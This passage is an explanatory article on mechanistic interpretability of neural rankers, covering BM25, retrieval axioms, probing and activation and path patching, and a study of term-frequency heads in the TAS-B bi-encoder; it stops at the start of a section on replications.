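# Mechanistic interpretability of neural ranking models: classical ranking signals and new ones

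## Ranking models, classical signals and the parts of a transformer

A search system takes a query and returns documents in order of how well they answer it. In information retrieval, the field that studies this problem, a "document" can be a web page, a PDF or a single paragraph. Comparing the query carefully with every document would take too much computation when a collection holds millions of them, so most systems work in stages. A fast first stage picks out perhaps a hundred candidates, and a reranker then scores those candidates more carefully and sorts them. The reranker can't recover a good document that the first stage missed.

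For decades, people wrote scoring formulas by hand. These formulas combined a few easily counted quantities, the classical signals: how often a query word occurs in the document, how rare the word is in the whole collection, and how long the document is. Neural ranking models, or rankers, instead learn to score from examples. They usually order documents much better, but nobody has written down the formula they use. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from the numbers inside a trained network, what the network computes. Researchers studying rankers have an unusually good starting point, because a strong hand-written solution to the same problem already exists and they can look for its parts in the network.

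### BM25

That solution is BM25, a formula from the 1990s that still supplies the first-stage candidates in many 2026 experiments. In the form that Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, give, the score of a document *d* for a query *q* is

$$\sum_{t \in q} \text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{\text{TF}(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{\text{TF}(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

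The sum runs over the terms *t* of the query. TF, term frequency, is the number of times the term occurs in the document. |*d*| is the document's length, avgdl is the average document length in the collection, and *k*₁ and *b* are constants that an engineer sets. IDF, inverse document frequency, measures how rare the term is in the collection. A common version is ln((*N* − *n* + 0.5) / (*n* + 0.5)), where *N* is the number of documents in the collection and *n* is the number that contain the term.

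With the typical settings *k*₁ = 1.2 and *b* = 0.75, and a document of average length, the fraction is 1.00 for one occurrence of a term, 1.375 for two and 1.571 for three. It reaches only 1.96 for ten occurrences and never exceeds *k*₁ + 1 = 2.2. This levelling-off is called saturation, and *k*₁ sets how soon it happens.

The parameter *b* controls how much a document's length affects its score. In a document twice as long as the average, one occurrence of a word is worth about 0.71 instead of 1.00, since a long text has more chances to contain any given word. The discount is deliberately partial. Two occurrences in the double-length document are worth 1.07, so repeating a document's full text doesn't lower its score.

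The rarity weight, IDF, makes a match on a rare word count for more. Suppose a collection has a million documents, of which 1,000 contain "Quebec" and 100,000 contain "city". The IDF values are 6.91 and 2.20. For the query "Quebec city", an average-length document with one "Quebec" and no "city" scores 6.91. One with three occurrences of "city" and no "Quebec" scores 3.45, and more repetitions of "city" could not raise its score above 4.83. A single "Quebec" in a document of twice the average length scores 4.90, slightly above that limit.

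### Five axioms

In *A Formal Study of Information Retrieval Heuristics*, Fang, Tao and Zhai (2004) proposed six constraints that any reasonable retrieval formula must satisfy. They checked three leading formulas, including BM25, and found that none satisfied all six unconditionally. Later researchers call such constraints axioms. Four of the six recur in work on neural rankers, along with STMC1, which Fang and Zhai (2006) introduced in *Semantic Term Matching in Axiomatic Approaches to Information Retrieval*.

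| Axiom | What it requires, other things equal | Part of BM25 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFC1 | More occurrences of a query term give a higher score | TF | Append "Quebec." to "Quebec is a small city in Canada." |
| TFC2 | Each further occurrence adds less than the one before | *k*₁ | Replace "It" with "Quebec", one sentence at a time |
| LNC1 | An extra word from outside the query does not raise the score | *b* | Append an unrelated sentence about a poem by Frost |
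| TDC | With equal numbers of matches, the document with more of the rarer term scores at least as high | IDF | Two "Quebec" and one "city", against one "Quebec" and two "city" |
| STMC1 | Words closer in meaning to the query term give a higher score | None | Append "Toronto." |

Lu and colleagues used small edits of this kind as test material. The matching of axioms to parts of BM25 follows their work, as do all the examples except the one for TDC.

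STMC1 is the axiom that BM25 cannot meet. Fang and Zhai illustrate it with the query "car" and two one-word documents, "vehicle" and "fish". A reader would rank "vehicle" first, but an exact-match formula scores both documents zero. Lu and colleagues therefore extend TF to "soft-TF", which also gives partial credit to words close in meaning to the query term. A ranker that used soft-TF in place of TF but otherwise matched BM25 could fairly be called a semantic BM25.

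BM25 does not always satisfy TDC. Suppose one average-length document matches "Quebec" three times and another matches "Quebec" twice and "city" once. TDC favours the first, but BM25 gives it 10.85 and the second 11.69, because after saturation a third "Quebec" adds less than a first "city". Fang and colleagues found that BM25 is sure to satisfy TDC if the favoured document contains the more common word at least as often as the other document contains the rarer one. The pair in the table meets that condition. They also noticed that the IDF in this version of BM25 is negative for a word that appears in more than half the documents. Each extra match on such a word lowers the score, which violates TFC1 as well.

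A ranker could therefore break an axiom and still compute exactly what BM25 does. It could also satisfy all five and compute something else, since Fang and colleagues offered their constraints as necessary conditions, not sufficient ones. The axioms are useful for generating tests, but passing a test doesn't show which formula the ranker computes.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all of today's neural rankers are transformers, the network design behind current language models. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network first looks up each token in an embedding matrix, which holds one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. A token's row is the same wherever the token appears, so the matrix could store a general property of a word, such as its rarity, but not how many times the word occurs in a particular document.

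The looked-up row is the initial value of a running vector at that token's position, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back (with some rescaling), so it makes sense to ask what one component contributed.

Each layer has two sorts of component. MLP layers, small feed-forward networks, transform the vector at each position separately. Attention heads move information between positions. For a position *i*, a head computes a match score *s* with every position *j* it can draw on, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and collects a weighted average of vectors *v* derived from those positions:

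$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}},\qquad \text{output}_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

A head "attends" to the positions where its attention weights are large. A head's label usually gives its layer and then its number, both counted from zero, so 10.1 is head 1 in layer 10.

The rule that weights sum to one has a consequence for ranking. Suppose that a head at the query token "Quebec" gives each "Quebec" in the document *r* times the weight of any other token, and that there are *n* other tokens. The share of attention that lands on the matches is then

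$$\frac{r\cdot\text{TF}}{r\cdot\text{TF}+n}=\frac{\text{TF}}{\text{TF}+n/r}$$

This is BM25's fraction, apart from a constant factor, with *n*/*r* in place of BM25's *k*₁ and length expression, and *n* grows with the length of the document. With *r* = 20 and *n* = 100, one, two and three matches receive 17%, 29% and 38% of the attention. With *n* = 200, one match receives 9%. A head that only matched words would therefore produce saturation and a length discount without any extra mechanism. This shows only that a transformer could implement something like BM25 with a simple mechanism. It also means that attention that levels off as a word repeats is, by itself, weak evidence that training taught the network anything special about saturation.

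### Where a ranker computes its score

Three kinds of ranker matter here, and they differ in where query and document meet.

A bi-encoder, or dense retriever, turns the query into one vector and the document into another, and the score is the dot product of the two. An engineer can compute all the document vectors ahead of time and store them, which makes bi-encoders fast enough to serve as a first stage. But because the model encodes the query and document separately, no attention head can compare a query token with a document token. Any information about term frequency that affects the score must already be in the document's vector, which the model computes without seeing the query.

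A cross-encoder takes query and document together. The best-known design builds on BERT, a language model from 2018 whose heads can attend both forwards and backwards in the text. The input begins with a special token named CLS, short for "classification", followed by the query, a separator, the document and another separator. CLS stands for no word. Its residual stream is a place for the network to gather evidence, and a final linear layer reads the score from it. In the notation of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), slightly simplified,

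$$s(q,d)=W\cdot h_{\text{CLS}}+b$$

where *h* is the final vector at the CLS position and *W* and *b* are learned (this *b* is unrelated to BM25's). Whatever a BERT-type cross-encoder computes about relevance has to reach that one position in order to count. The cost is a full run of the network for every query-document pair.

An LLM reranker is a large language model that reorders candidate documents, either after fine-tuning or with only a prompt. *A Comparative Reproducibility Study of Jev and Leading Reranking Models* (Ebrahimi, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2026) groups these methods by how many documents go into one prompt. Pointwise methods score one document at a time. Pairwise methods ask the model which of two documents is better, and a hundred candidates make 4,950 pairs. Listwise methods put many documents in the prompt and have the model write out an order, usually in overlapping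 windows because long lists make the results worse.

In *Project Greenhouse*, Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026) describe Gaggle, a pointwise reranker with about 3.2 billion parameters that they trained from scratch at the University of Waterloo. It has 34 layers of 17 heads each, 578 in all. The prompt gives the query, then the passage, then the word "Relevant" and a colon. An ordinary language model would produce a logit, or raw score, for every next token at the colon. Gaggle keeps only two of these, and its relevance score is the logit for "true" minus the logit for "false". Gaggle therefore computes its score at the colon, as a BERT-type ranker does at CLS.

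Gaggle's attention is causal, so each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Because the query comes before the passage, information can flow from query tokens to passage tokens but not back. This affects where to trace matching signals. In a BERT-type cross-encoder, evidence that the document matches a query token such as "Quebec" can build up at that token, whereas in Gaggle it has to build up at passage positions or at the end of the prompt.

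### Training data and a measure of success

Many of these models learned ranking from MS MARCO, a Microsoft dataset of web search queries with passages that annotators marked as answering them. *Diagnosing BERT with Retrieval Heuristics* (Câmara and Hauff, 2022) reports 3,213,835 web documents and 367,013 training queries, such as "what is a flail chest", for the 2019 TREC Deep Learning track, a shared evaluation that uses MS MARCO queries. MS MARCO also makes up 55.2% of the data on which Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Gaggle. Passages that the annotators left unmarked may still answer the query, and in the dataset used for Gaggle, language models find and relabel such passages.

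The usual yardstick is NDCG@10, normalised discounted cumulative gain over the top ten results. Each document has a relevance grade, and the measure adds up the grades of the top ten after dividing the grade at rank *i* by log₂(*i* + 1):

$$\text{NDCG@10}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{\text{grade}_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

*Z* is the same sum for the best possible ordering, so a perfect list scores 1. If there is only one relevant document, the score is 1.00 when it is at rank 1, 0.50 at rank 3, and 0.29 at rank 10.

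Lin and colleagues used BM25 to fetch 100 candidates per query and averaged NDCG@10 over five years of TREC Deep Learning tests. BM25's order scored 0.393. Gaggle's scored 0.641, close to the 0.653 of GPT-6.1 Sol, a much more general OpenAI model that they prompted to rank lists. Sorting the same candidates by the human judgments gave 0.789, the highest score any reranker could have reached with them.

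Large models of this sort lead the field. Oldridge (2026), in *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank*, presents embedding models and pointwise rerankers at 1 and 8 billion parameters, and Ma (2026), in *Yuanbao-Reranker*, presents rerankers of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters built on the open language model Qwen3. Interpretability work has often used much smaller networks. Lu and colleagues analyzed the internals of a 12-layer cross-encoder, ms-marco-MiniLM-L-12-v2. Small models of that type are still in use. *Towards Retrieval Augmented Generation in High-Energy and Astroparticle Physics* (2026) describes a literature search that reranks papers with the six-layer version of the same model.

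On the 2019 TREC test, Ebrahimi and colleagues measured a score of 0.732 for the sibling model, against 0.497 for BM25 and 0.748 for the best setting of the general-purpose GPT-4o-mini. They also tested it on six sets of questions where finding the right document takes several steps of reasoning, and it did worse than BM25 on five of them. A small cross-encoder trained on MS MARCO is therefore a strong ranker for ordinary web questions but an unreliable one for very different questions. Whatever researchers find inside it explains its success on ordinary web questions.

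### The open question

Some early neural rankers had explicit components for term frequency and rarity, which their designers copied from BM25. Transformers have no such components. They are trained on queries, passages and relevance labels, and the labels don't record how often a word occurs. If a trained transformer ranker contains a classical signal, it learned that signal because it helped predict relevance.

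A neural ranker might learn something like BM25, since BM25 works and attention can imitate its central fraction without being designed to. But a ranker that beats BM25 by a quarter of a point on a scale from 0 to 1 must also do something BM25 doesn't. Câmara and Hauff tested DistilBERT, a compressed BERT that they had fine-tuned for ranking, on pairs of real web documents whose order could be predicted from nine axioms. The model adhered to none of the nine, yet it outperformed a classical baseline by 40%. Lu and colleagues looked inside a model instead of only at its rankings, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, which they state in their title.

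Few other studies exist, and the *Tutorial on Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) at ECIR, a European conference on information retrieval, called the approach "largely unexplored" in the field. The existing studies use probing, which tests whether a quantity can be read off a network's internal vectors, and patching, which changes those vectors and measures the effect on the score. They all investigate whether trained rankers rebuild the classical signals, learn others, or do both.

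## What it takes to show that a ranker uses a signal

Câmara and Hauff's conclusions seem incompatible with those of Lu and colleagues, partly because tests of a ranker's output support different claims than experiments on its internals do. "The ranker has learned term frequency" can mean at least three things.

### Encoded, used, computed

A ranker encodes a signal if the signal can be read from the network's activations, the numbers the network produces while processing a text. It uses the signal if changing the signal inside the network changes the score. The signal is computed by known components if researchers can identify the components that produce it and trace its path to the score.

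A ranker can encode a signal, such as document length, without using it. Suppose a cross-encoder's final CLS vector has only two entries, one for how well the document's topic fits the query and one for the document's word count. If the scoring layer gives these entries the weights 1 and 0, then a 250-word document and a 900-word document on equally fitting topics get the same score, even though the vector records their lengths exactly. Real rankers probably often encode signals they don't use, because BERT learned from general text before it learned to rank, and much of what it learned has no bearing on relevance.

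If the second weight is −0.001 instead, overwriting 250 with 900 lowers the score by 0.65, so this ranker does use length. But the experiment doesn't show where the 250 came from. One head might have counted the words, or an early layer might have picked up the position of the last separator. *Weight Patching* (2026) makes the general point that an activation can affect the output even when the module where researchers found it does not implement the capability.

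Lu and colleagues found a direction in the embedding matrix that correlates with IDF, so rarity is encoded there. They then showed that the ranker uses this signal by editing the entries for single words, which moved the scores as predicted.

A ranker that uses a signal must encode it somehow, but perhaps in a form that a simple readout misses. Failing to read out a signal is therefore only weak evidence that the ranker lacks it.

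### What counts as a new signal

A signal is new if changing it changes the score and it is not a function of the classical signals. One way to test the second condition is to compare two documents that have the same length and the same count of every query term but differ in the proposed signal. For the query "dog bites man", BM25 gives "a dog bites a man" and "a man bites a dog" the same score. A ranker that scores the first higher must be using something else, in this case word order. Soft-TF also counts as new, although it is closely related to TF. An unfamiliar formula built from TF, IDF and length does not count.

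Correlation with BM25 can't establish whether a ranker uses classical signals or new ones. Lu and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.42 between their cross-encoder's scores and those of a tuned BM25. A linear function of BM25 therefore accounts for 18% of the variance in the cross-encoder's scores (0.42² ≈ 0.18). The other 82% could come from new signals, or from the classical ones in a different combination. Lu and colleagues note that the model may implement other term-matching formulas.

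A high correlation would be just as hard to interpret. Documents about Quebec usually contain the word "Quebec" several times, so a ranker that scored documents only by topic, without counting words, would still tend to correlate with BM25.

### Behavioural tests

The earliest studies treated the ranker as a black box. For each query, Câmara and Hauff took the top 100 documents according to query likelihood, another classical formula. They searched these for pairs to which an axiom applied (triples, for TFC2) and counted how often DistilBERT ordered them as the axiom requires. For the five axioms introduced earlier, the fractions were:

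| Axiom | Human judgments agree with axiom | Query likelihood obeys | DistilBERT obeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFC1 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| TFC2 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| TDC | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| LNC1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| STMC1 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

DistilBERT's results look like coin flips, yet it was the better ranker of the two. The human judgments help to explain this. They often contradict the axioms, so a ranker that followed people's judgments closely would have to break some of the rules. (The figures for TFC2 and TDC are shaky, because only 17 and 11 cases included a document that annotators had marked as relevant.)

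The bigger problem is that the pairs are real documents, which differ in many ways besides the one the axiom describes. A ranker that gave some weight to term frequency and much more to topic could easily score 0.61 on TFC1. Câmara and Hauff concluded that BERT had learned nothing related to the axioms, but their results don't rule out that it uses the signals behind them.

They got a much clearer result with documents they made themselves. The axiom LNC2 requires that duplicating a document's whole text should not lower its score. DistilBERT almost always scored the doubled document below the original. The two differed only in the repetition, so the repetition must have caused the lower score. Later researchers mostly build their diagnostic datasets this way, from small edits.

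*How Different are Pre-trained Transformers for Text Ranking?* (Rau and Kamps, 2022) compares a BERT cross-encoder with BM25 on the 2020 TREC passage task. The cross-encoder reordered BM25's top 1,000 passages and raised NDCG@10 from 0.50 to 0.69. Only 33% of the passages in its top ten came from BM25's top ten. Another 41% came from ranks 11 to 100, and the rest came from lower ranks.

Rau and Kamps then replaced parts of the passages with BERT's [MASK] token. When they masked everything except the query words, NDCG@10 fell to 0.32, well below BM25. When they masked only the query words, it was 0.50, the same as BM25 on the intact text. They concluded that the cross-encoder makes too little use of exact matches and owes its effectiveness mainly to context.

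The second test is fairly good evidence for a signal beyond BM25, which would have scored at random there. It isn't conclusive, because BERT was originally trained largely to guess hidden words and may have partly restored the query words, and because the number of placeholders still equals the number of query-word occurrences. The first test is weaker evidence. A passage made up almost entirely of placeholders resembles nothing in the training data, so a ranker that relies heavily on exact matches in normal text might still fail on it.

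### Probing and ablation

A probe is a small model, often a linear regression, that predicts a quantity from activations. To probe layer 5 for term frequency (TF), a researcher collects the layer's vector *h* for thousands of query-document pairs and fits weights *w* and a constant *c* so that *w*·*h* + *c* is close to the known TF. If the probe also predicts TF accurately for new pairs, layer 5 encodes TF.

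Probing works for almost any quantity, but it yields only correlations. Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026), in *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, add that results become hard to interpret if the probe is too powerful. Such a probe may compute a quantity that the network never computed. They left probing out of their study of three cross-encoders because they found it hard to connect to the models' mechanisms. Attention patterns have a similar limit. A head that attends to repeated words could be matching them, but the score may not depend on the head's output.

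Ablation is the simplest way to intervene in the network. A researcher overwrites a component's output with zeros or with its average over many inputs and runs the model again. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation.

Ablation removes everything a component carries, so if ranking gets worse without a word-matching head, the cause may be the lost matching or something else the head does. Ablation can also understate a head's importance. In language models, "backup" heads sometimes take over when researchers disable the usual ones, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case where backup heads compensated for about 70% of the loss. At that rate, a head that normally adds 1.0 to the score would appear to add only 0.3.

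### Activation patching

Activation patching is more selective than deleting a component's output. The researcher replaces that output with the one the same component produced on a slightly different input. *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models* (Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff, 2024) adapted the method to ranking.

One of their examples uses the query "average snowfall nyc" and a sentence that gives New York's average snowfall. The perturbed document has an extra "snowfall" at the end. The baseline document has a filler such as "a" in the same place, so that the two have equal length and every token lines up. The model runs once on each document, and the researcher stores the activations from the perturbed run. In a third run the model processes the baseline document again, but with one stored activation, say the output of a single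 head, in place of its own. The measure of the effect is

$$\frac{s_{\text{patched}}-s_{\text{baseline}}}{s_{\text{perturbed}}-s_{\text{baseline}}}$$

If the baseline scores 10.0, the perturbed document 12.0 and the patched run 11.5, the result is 1.5/2.0 = 0.75, so the patch recovered three quarters of the extra word's effect. A value of 0 means the patch had no effect and 1 means full recovery, but values can also fall below 0 or above 1.

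The measure becomes unstable when the perturbation barely moves the score. Suppose the perturbed document scores 10.02 instead of 12.0. A patched score of 10.05 gives 2.5, and one of 9.95 gives −2.5. With a perturbed score of 12.0, they would give 0.025 and −0.025. An average over many documents can therefore depend mostly on a few pairs with tiny denominators.

Chen and colleagues therefore needed perturbations that change the ranker's score. For the query "What is the acceptance rate at Wellesley?", an extra "Wellesley" should raise the score noticeably, while an extra "the" may not change it. From about 6,800 queries, they kept the 100 whose scores changed most. This makes the measurements cleaner, but their findings describe only the 1.5% of queries on which the ranker reacted most strongly to the edit.

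The direction of the patch also affects what the experiment tests. Chen and colleagues always copied activations from the document they expected to score higher into the run on the other document. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising, and it tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore an effect. Copying the other way, which they call noising, tests whether the activation is necessary for the effect.

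Patching one head at a time in only one direction can't establish that a head is unimportant. Suppose that a late head raises the score only when one earlier head has matched "Quebec" and another has matched "city". Denoising either earlier head alone has no effect, so a researcher who only denoised would miss both, but noising either one removes the score increase and shows that the head matters. If a match from either head were enough, the researcher would need denoising to find them, because the late head would still raise the score when only one was noised.

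Patching also finds only components that react to the difference between the two documents. If the documents differ only by an extra "snowfall", patching will not reveal a head that responds to how well a passage is written. A patch late in the residual stream can restore the whole effect because the earlier layers have already computed the signal. By itself, activation patching shows that a ranker uses a signal, but not which components compute it.

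### Path patching

Patching a head can change the score directly or through later components that read the head's output. Activation patching measures both effects together, as *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) explains, while path patching separates them. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced path patching to find the circuit that the language model GPT-2 small uses to predict that, when a story mentions John and Mary and John gives something away, the recipient is Mary.

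Lu and colleagues applied the method to a cross-encoder. To measure the effect of one component, the sender, on another, the receiver, they run the model four times:

1. Run the baseline document and store all activations.
2. Run the perturbed document and store all activations.
3. Run the baseline document with the sender's output from run 2. Freeze every other component at its value from run 1, except the receiver, which recomputes. Store the receiver's new value.
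4. Run the baseline document with that value in the receiver, let everything after it compute normally, and record the score.

A toy network shows why the freezing matters. Head M outputs 1 when it detects a match and 0 otherwise. Head C copies M, head R adds M and C, and the score is 2M + 3R. Ordinary activation patching of M from 0 to 1 raises the score by 8. With C and R frozen, the direct path from M to the score contributes 2. With only C frozen, the direct path from M to R contributes another 3. The path from M through C to R contributes the remaining 3.

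If C were free to change in the third run, M would appear to send 6 points of signal directly to R. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) uses an unfrozen variant and cautions that it doesn't establish direct communication between two heads. What counts as "direct" also depends on what the researcher freezes. The original method freezes only the attention heads, so a signal may still pass through MLP layers, whereas Lu and colleagues describe freezing everything else.

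They worked backwards from the score, which was the first receiver. The heads with the largest direct effects on it became the next receivers, and so on down to the embeddings. The result is a candidate circuit, which comes closest to showing how a ranker computes a signal. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) extends the method to any set of paths, so a researcher can test a whole proposed circuit at once and reject it if it fails.

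Patching takes a lot of computation. Gaggle's 578 heads form 162,129 pairs in which one head sits in an earlier layer than the other, and testing each pair of heads takes two extra runs for every pair of documents. Vast and colleagues describe patching as hard to scale and used methods that need less computation for their three models.

### A change in score need not change the ranking

All these measurements concern scores, but a search engine's users only ever see an order. Take any ranker *s* and add a number that depends on the query alone:

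$$s'(q,d)=s(q,d)+c(q)$$

For any two documents, *s*′(*q*, *d*₁) − *s*′(*q*, *d*₂) = *s*(*q*, *d*₁) − *s*(*q*, *d*₂), because *c*(*q*) cancels. Every score has changed, but every ranking stays the same, and so does every NDCG value.

Training often leaves *c*(*q*) free to take any value. A common loss for a relevant document *i* and a less relevant document *j* is

$$\ln\left(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\right)$$

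which contains only the difference between the scores. *RD-Suite* (2023) shows that the same holds for the usual loss over whole lists, and contrasts this with classification, where the raw outputs have a clear meaning as probabilities. As a result, *Explain then Rank* (2024) notes, scores from rankers trained this way aren't calibrated: a 7 for one query need not mean the same as a 7 for another. Lu and colleagues' cross-encoder learned to classify single documents as relevant or not, so its training did constrain *c*(*q*). The constant still can't affect its rankings.

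Now let δ(*q*, *d*) be the amount by which some intervention changes a document's score. If *d*₁ starts above *d*₂, the intervention reverses them only when

$$\delta(q,d_2)-\delta(q,d_1)>s(q,d_1)-s(q,d_2)$$

Only differences in δ between candidates can change the ranking. Suppose three documents score 5.0, 4.0 and 3.0. An intervention that lowers every score by 3.0 has an average effect of 3.0 but doesn't change the order. Lowering only the first document's score by 1.2 has an average effect of 0.4, but it moves the second document to the top.

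When two versions of a document are compared for the same query, a component that depends only on the query has the same activation in both runs, so patching it has no effect. Ablating that component can still change the score, as can patching in its activation from a different query. Even with paired documents, a head may add the same two points to every candidate that receives an extra query word, which leaves the order of those candidates unchanged. For language models, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend measuring the difference between the raw scores of two answers, which cancels anything that raises both equally. For a ranker, the equivalent is the difference between two competing documents' scores.

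Correlations over many queries have the same weakness. Suppose a feature takes the values 1, 2 and 3 for the three documents of one query, whose scores are 3, 2 and 1. For a second query, the feature values are 11, 12 and 13 and the scores are 13, 12 and 11. The correlation over all six documents is 0.95, yet sorting by the feature would exactly reverse both rankings. BM25 is prone to this problem because its scores tend to be higher for queries with more words or rarer ones. Computing the correlation within each query and then averaging avoids the problem.

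### MechIR

*MechIR* (Parry, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a Python package for experiments of this kind. The package extends TransformerLens, a widely used tool for reading and editing language models' activations, to bi-encoders and cross-encoders. A user writes a function that edits a document, for example by appending a query word, and the package prepares the pairs and performs the three runs of activation patching. It can patch single attention heads, or a layer's residual stream, attention output or MLP output at each token position. Path patching was planned but not yet supported in the 2025 version.

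In an analysis they call preliminary, Parry and colleagues added either a random query word or the rarest one to 1,000 texts from the 2019 and 2020 TREC tests. Several heads in the cross-encoder responded consistently, most of them in the final layers. In the bi-encoder, the effect was spread across heads and none stood out, although Chen and colleagues had earlier traced it to four heads in the bi-encoder TAS-B.

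### Doubts about circuits

Researchers usually judge a circuit by replacing all signals from outside it and checking whether the model's output stays the same. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether this "faithfulness" score correctly identifies the better of two circuits of equal size. They ran four automatic search methods on four language-model tasks and used activations from other prompts as replacements. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better score reproduced the full model's answers less well on new prompts.

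These mistakes reduced agreement with the full model only slightly, by 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points on average. They were more frequent when Geng and colleagues used zeros as replacements, at 38% to 44% of pairs. The replacement itself seems to be a cause, since it gives a circuit's components inputs they would never normally receive. When Geng and colleagues restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases, the score switched to the better circuit in 96. However, they defined "better" by agreement on answers, and two different mechanisms could produce the same answers. The study is therefore a good reason to distrust small differences in faithfulness, but much weaker evidence against circuits that people have traced path by path.

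In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) raise the problem that patching one signal at a time may not show whether a ranker multiplies two signals, as BM25 does with term frequency and rarity. Suppose a ranker holds a match signal of 1 and a rarity signal of 3, and multiplies them to get 3. Patching only the match signal to 2 gives 6, and patching only the rarity signal to 5 gives 5. The formula 3 × match + rarity − 3 gives the same three results without multiplying the signals together. The two formulas give different results only when both signals are patched at once, with 10 for the product and 8 for the sum.

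Kadu and colleagues proved general results of this kind for idealised connections and examined 185 runs on three language models. In 171 of them, the interaction they sought was over ten times more visible, in mean square, when they patched two places together. The resulting error may be small in practice. On the circuit from *Interpretability in the Wild*, changing an earlier head altered the measured effect of a later one by a median of only 2.62%. But none of their models was a ranker, and BM25's multiplication is the kind of interaction that patching one place at a time can miss.

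## Counting query terms: frequency, repetition and length in a bi-encoder

Chen and colleagues used patching experiments to look for term frequency in TAS-B, a bi-encoder built on DistilBERT and trained to rank on MS MARCO. A bi-encoder seems an unlikely place to find this signal, because it encodes a document without information about which words anyone will search for. TAS-B has 72 attention heads, 12 in each of its six layers, which keeps the number of patching runs manageable. It takes a text's vector from the CLS position.

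### How a document vector can carry a count

The query's vector stays the same when a researcher edits the document. If the edit changes the document's vector from *d* to *d*′, the score changes by

$$q\cdot d' - q\cdot d = q\cdot(d'-d)$$

An extra "snowfall" therefore raises the score for the query "average snowfall nyc" if it shifts the document's vector in a direction that the query's vector shares. The encoder can do this without access to the query, but it has to shift every document's vector in roughly the same direction whenever "snowfall" occurs, and place queries about snowfall in that direction too.

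In the simplest version, every word has its own unit vector, perpendicular to all the others, and a text's vector is the sum of its words' vectors. A document with two "snowfall"s and one "nyc" then scores 2 + 1 = 3 for the query, which is plain term counting. TAS-B can't do this exactly, because its vectors have 768 entries and so allow only 768 perpendicular directions, while DistilBERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens. The encoder has to record words approximately and represent some more distinctly than others.

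Repetition helps identify those words, because a word that recurs usually names what the text is about. The network can detect repetition without a query, because an attention head at one "snowfall" only has to find another "snowfall" in the same text.

### The insertion experiment

Chen and colleagues tested the axiom TFC1, under which a document should score higher when it contains more occurrences of a query term. They used the document pairs described earlier, in which one document ends in an extra query term and the other in the filler "a". They edited the top 100 documents for each of the 100 most affected queries, which gave about 10,000 pairs. In a second test, they replaced every occurrence of a query term with filler.

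They first patched the residual stream one position at a time and sorted the positions into six classes: CLS, the inserted word, earlier occurrences of the same word, other query words, the remaining words, and the final separator. In the early layers, patching the inserted word and its earlier occurrences raised the score. In layers 4 and 5, the effect moved to CLS.

Part of that result is unavoidable. If the two documents differ in a single token, patching that token at the input of the first layer turns one document into the other, so it must recover the whole effect, and patching any other position there must have no effect. At the output of the final layer, the score depends only on CLS. Any edit that changes the score will therefore appear to move from the edited token to CLS. The experiment can still show at what depth this happens and whether the signal passes through other positions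 on the way.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff, 2026) includes mean-pooled bi-encoders, which average the vectors at all positions instead of reading from CLS. In a mean-pooled DistilBERT, the effect of swapping gendered words in documents stayed at the swapped words through all the layers. In a version that reads from CLS, the effect moved to CLS late in the network, as in TAS-B.

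### Four heads

Chen and colleagues found little effect when they patched a whole layer's attention output or MLP output at one position at a time. Patching single heads at all positions at once gave much clearer results, and four of the 72 heads stood out (0.9, 1.6, 2.3 and 3.8). Patching these heads recovered more than the full effect of the extra word in the top 10% of documents for each query, but had almost no effect in the bottom 10%. Ablating the four heads, with either zeros or average values, also greatly reduced performance.

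Heads 0.9 and 1.6 attend mainly from the inserted word to other occurrences of the same word, so Chen and colleagues call them duplicate token heads. Heads 2.3 and 3.8 don't attend to duplicates. Much of the attention in the middle layers goes to the separator, which earlier researchers had described as a place where BERT's heads put unneeded attention. Chen and colleagues proposed that the early heads detect repetition and write the result into the residual stream, and that the middle heads combine it with other evidence and spread it over the document.

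The evidence for this division is weaker than the evidence for the heads themselves. Activation patching doesn't show whether head 2.3 uses the output of head 0.9. After publication, Chen and colleagues found a bug in their plotting code and issued corrected figures. They had originally reported that patching the early heads only at duplicates of the query term raised the score by more than 75%. In the corrected caption, they report only that the score increases, and they concede in an accompanying note that patching alone now separates the early and middle heads less clearly. The remaining evidence is mostly the difference in attention patterns.

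The heads may matter only in high-ranked documents because, as Chen and colleagues suggest, they amplify existing signs of relevance. A simpler possible explanation is that some low-ranked documents lacked the word before it was inserted, so a head that matches duplicates had nothing to match. Every document contained at least one query term, but not necessarily the inserted one. For example, a low-ranked document for "average snowfall nyc" might mention New York but not snowfall. Comparing high- and low-ranked documents with the same number of occurrences of "snowfall" would separate the two explanations.

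### Two replications

Two groups at the University of Amsterdam, with one author in common, repeated the work in 2025. Their papers are van Marken and Petcu (2025), *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers*, and Savolainen, Amjad and Petcu (2025), *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models*. The results for individual heads were:

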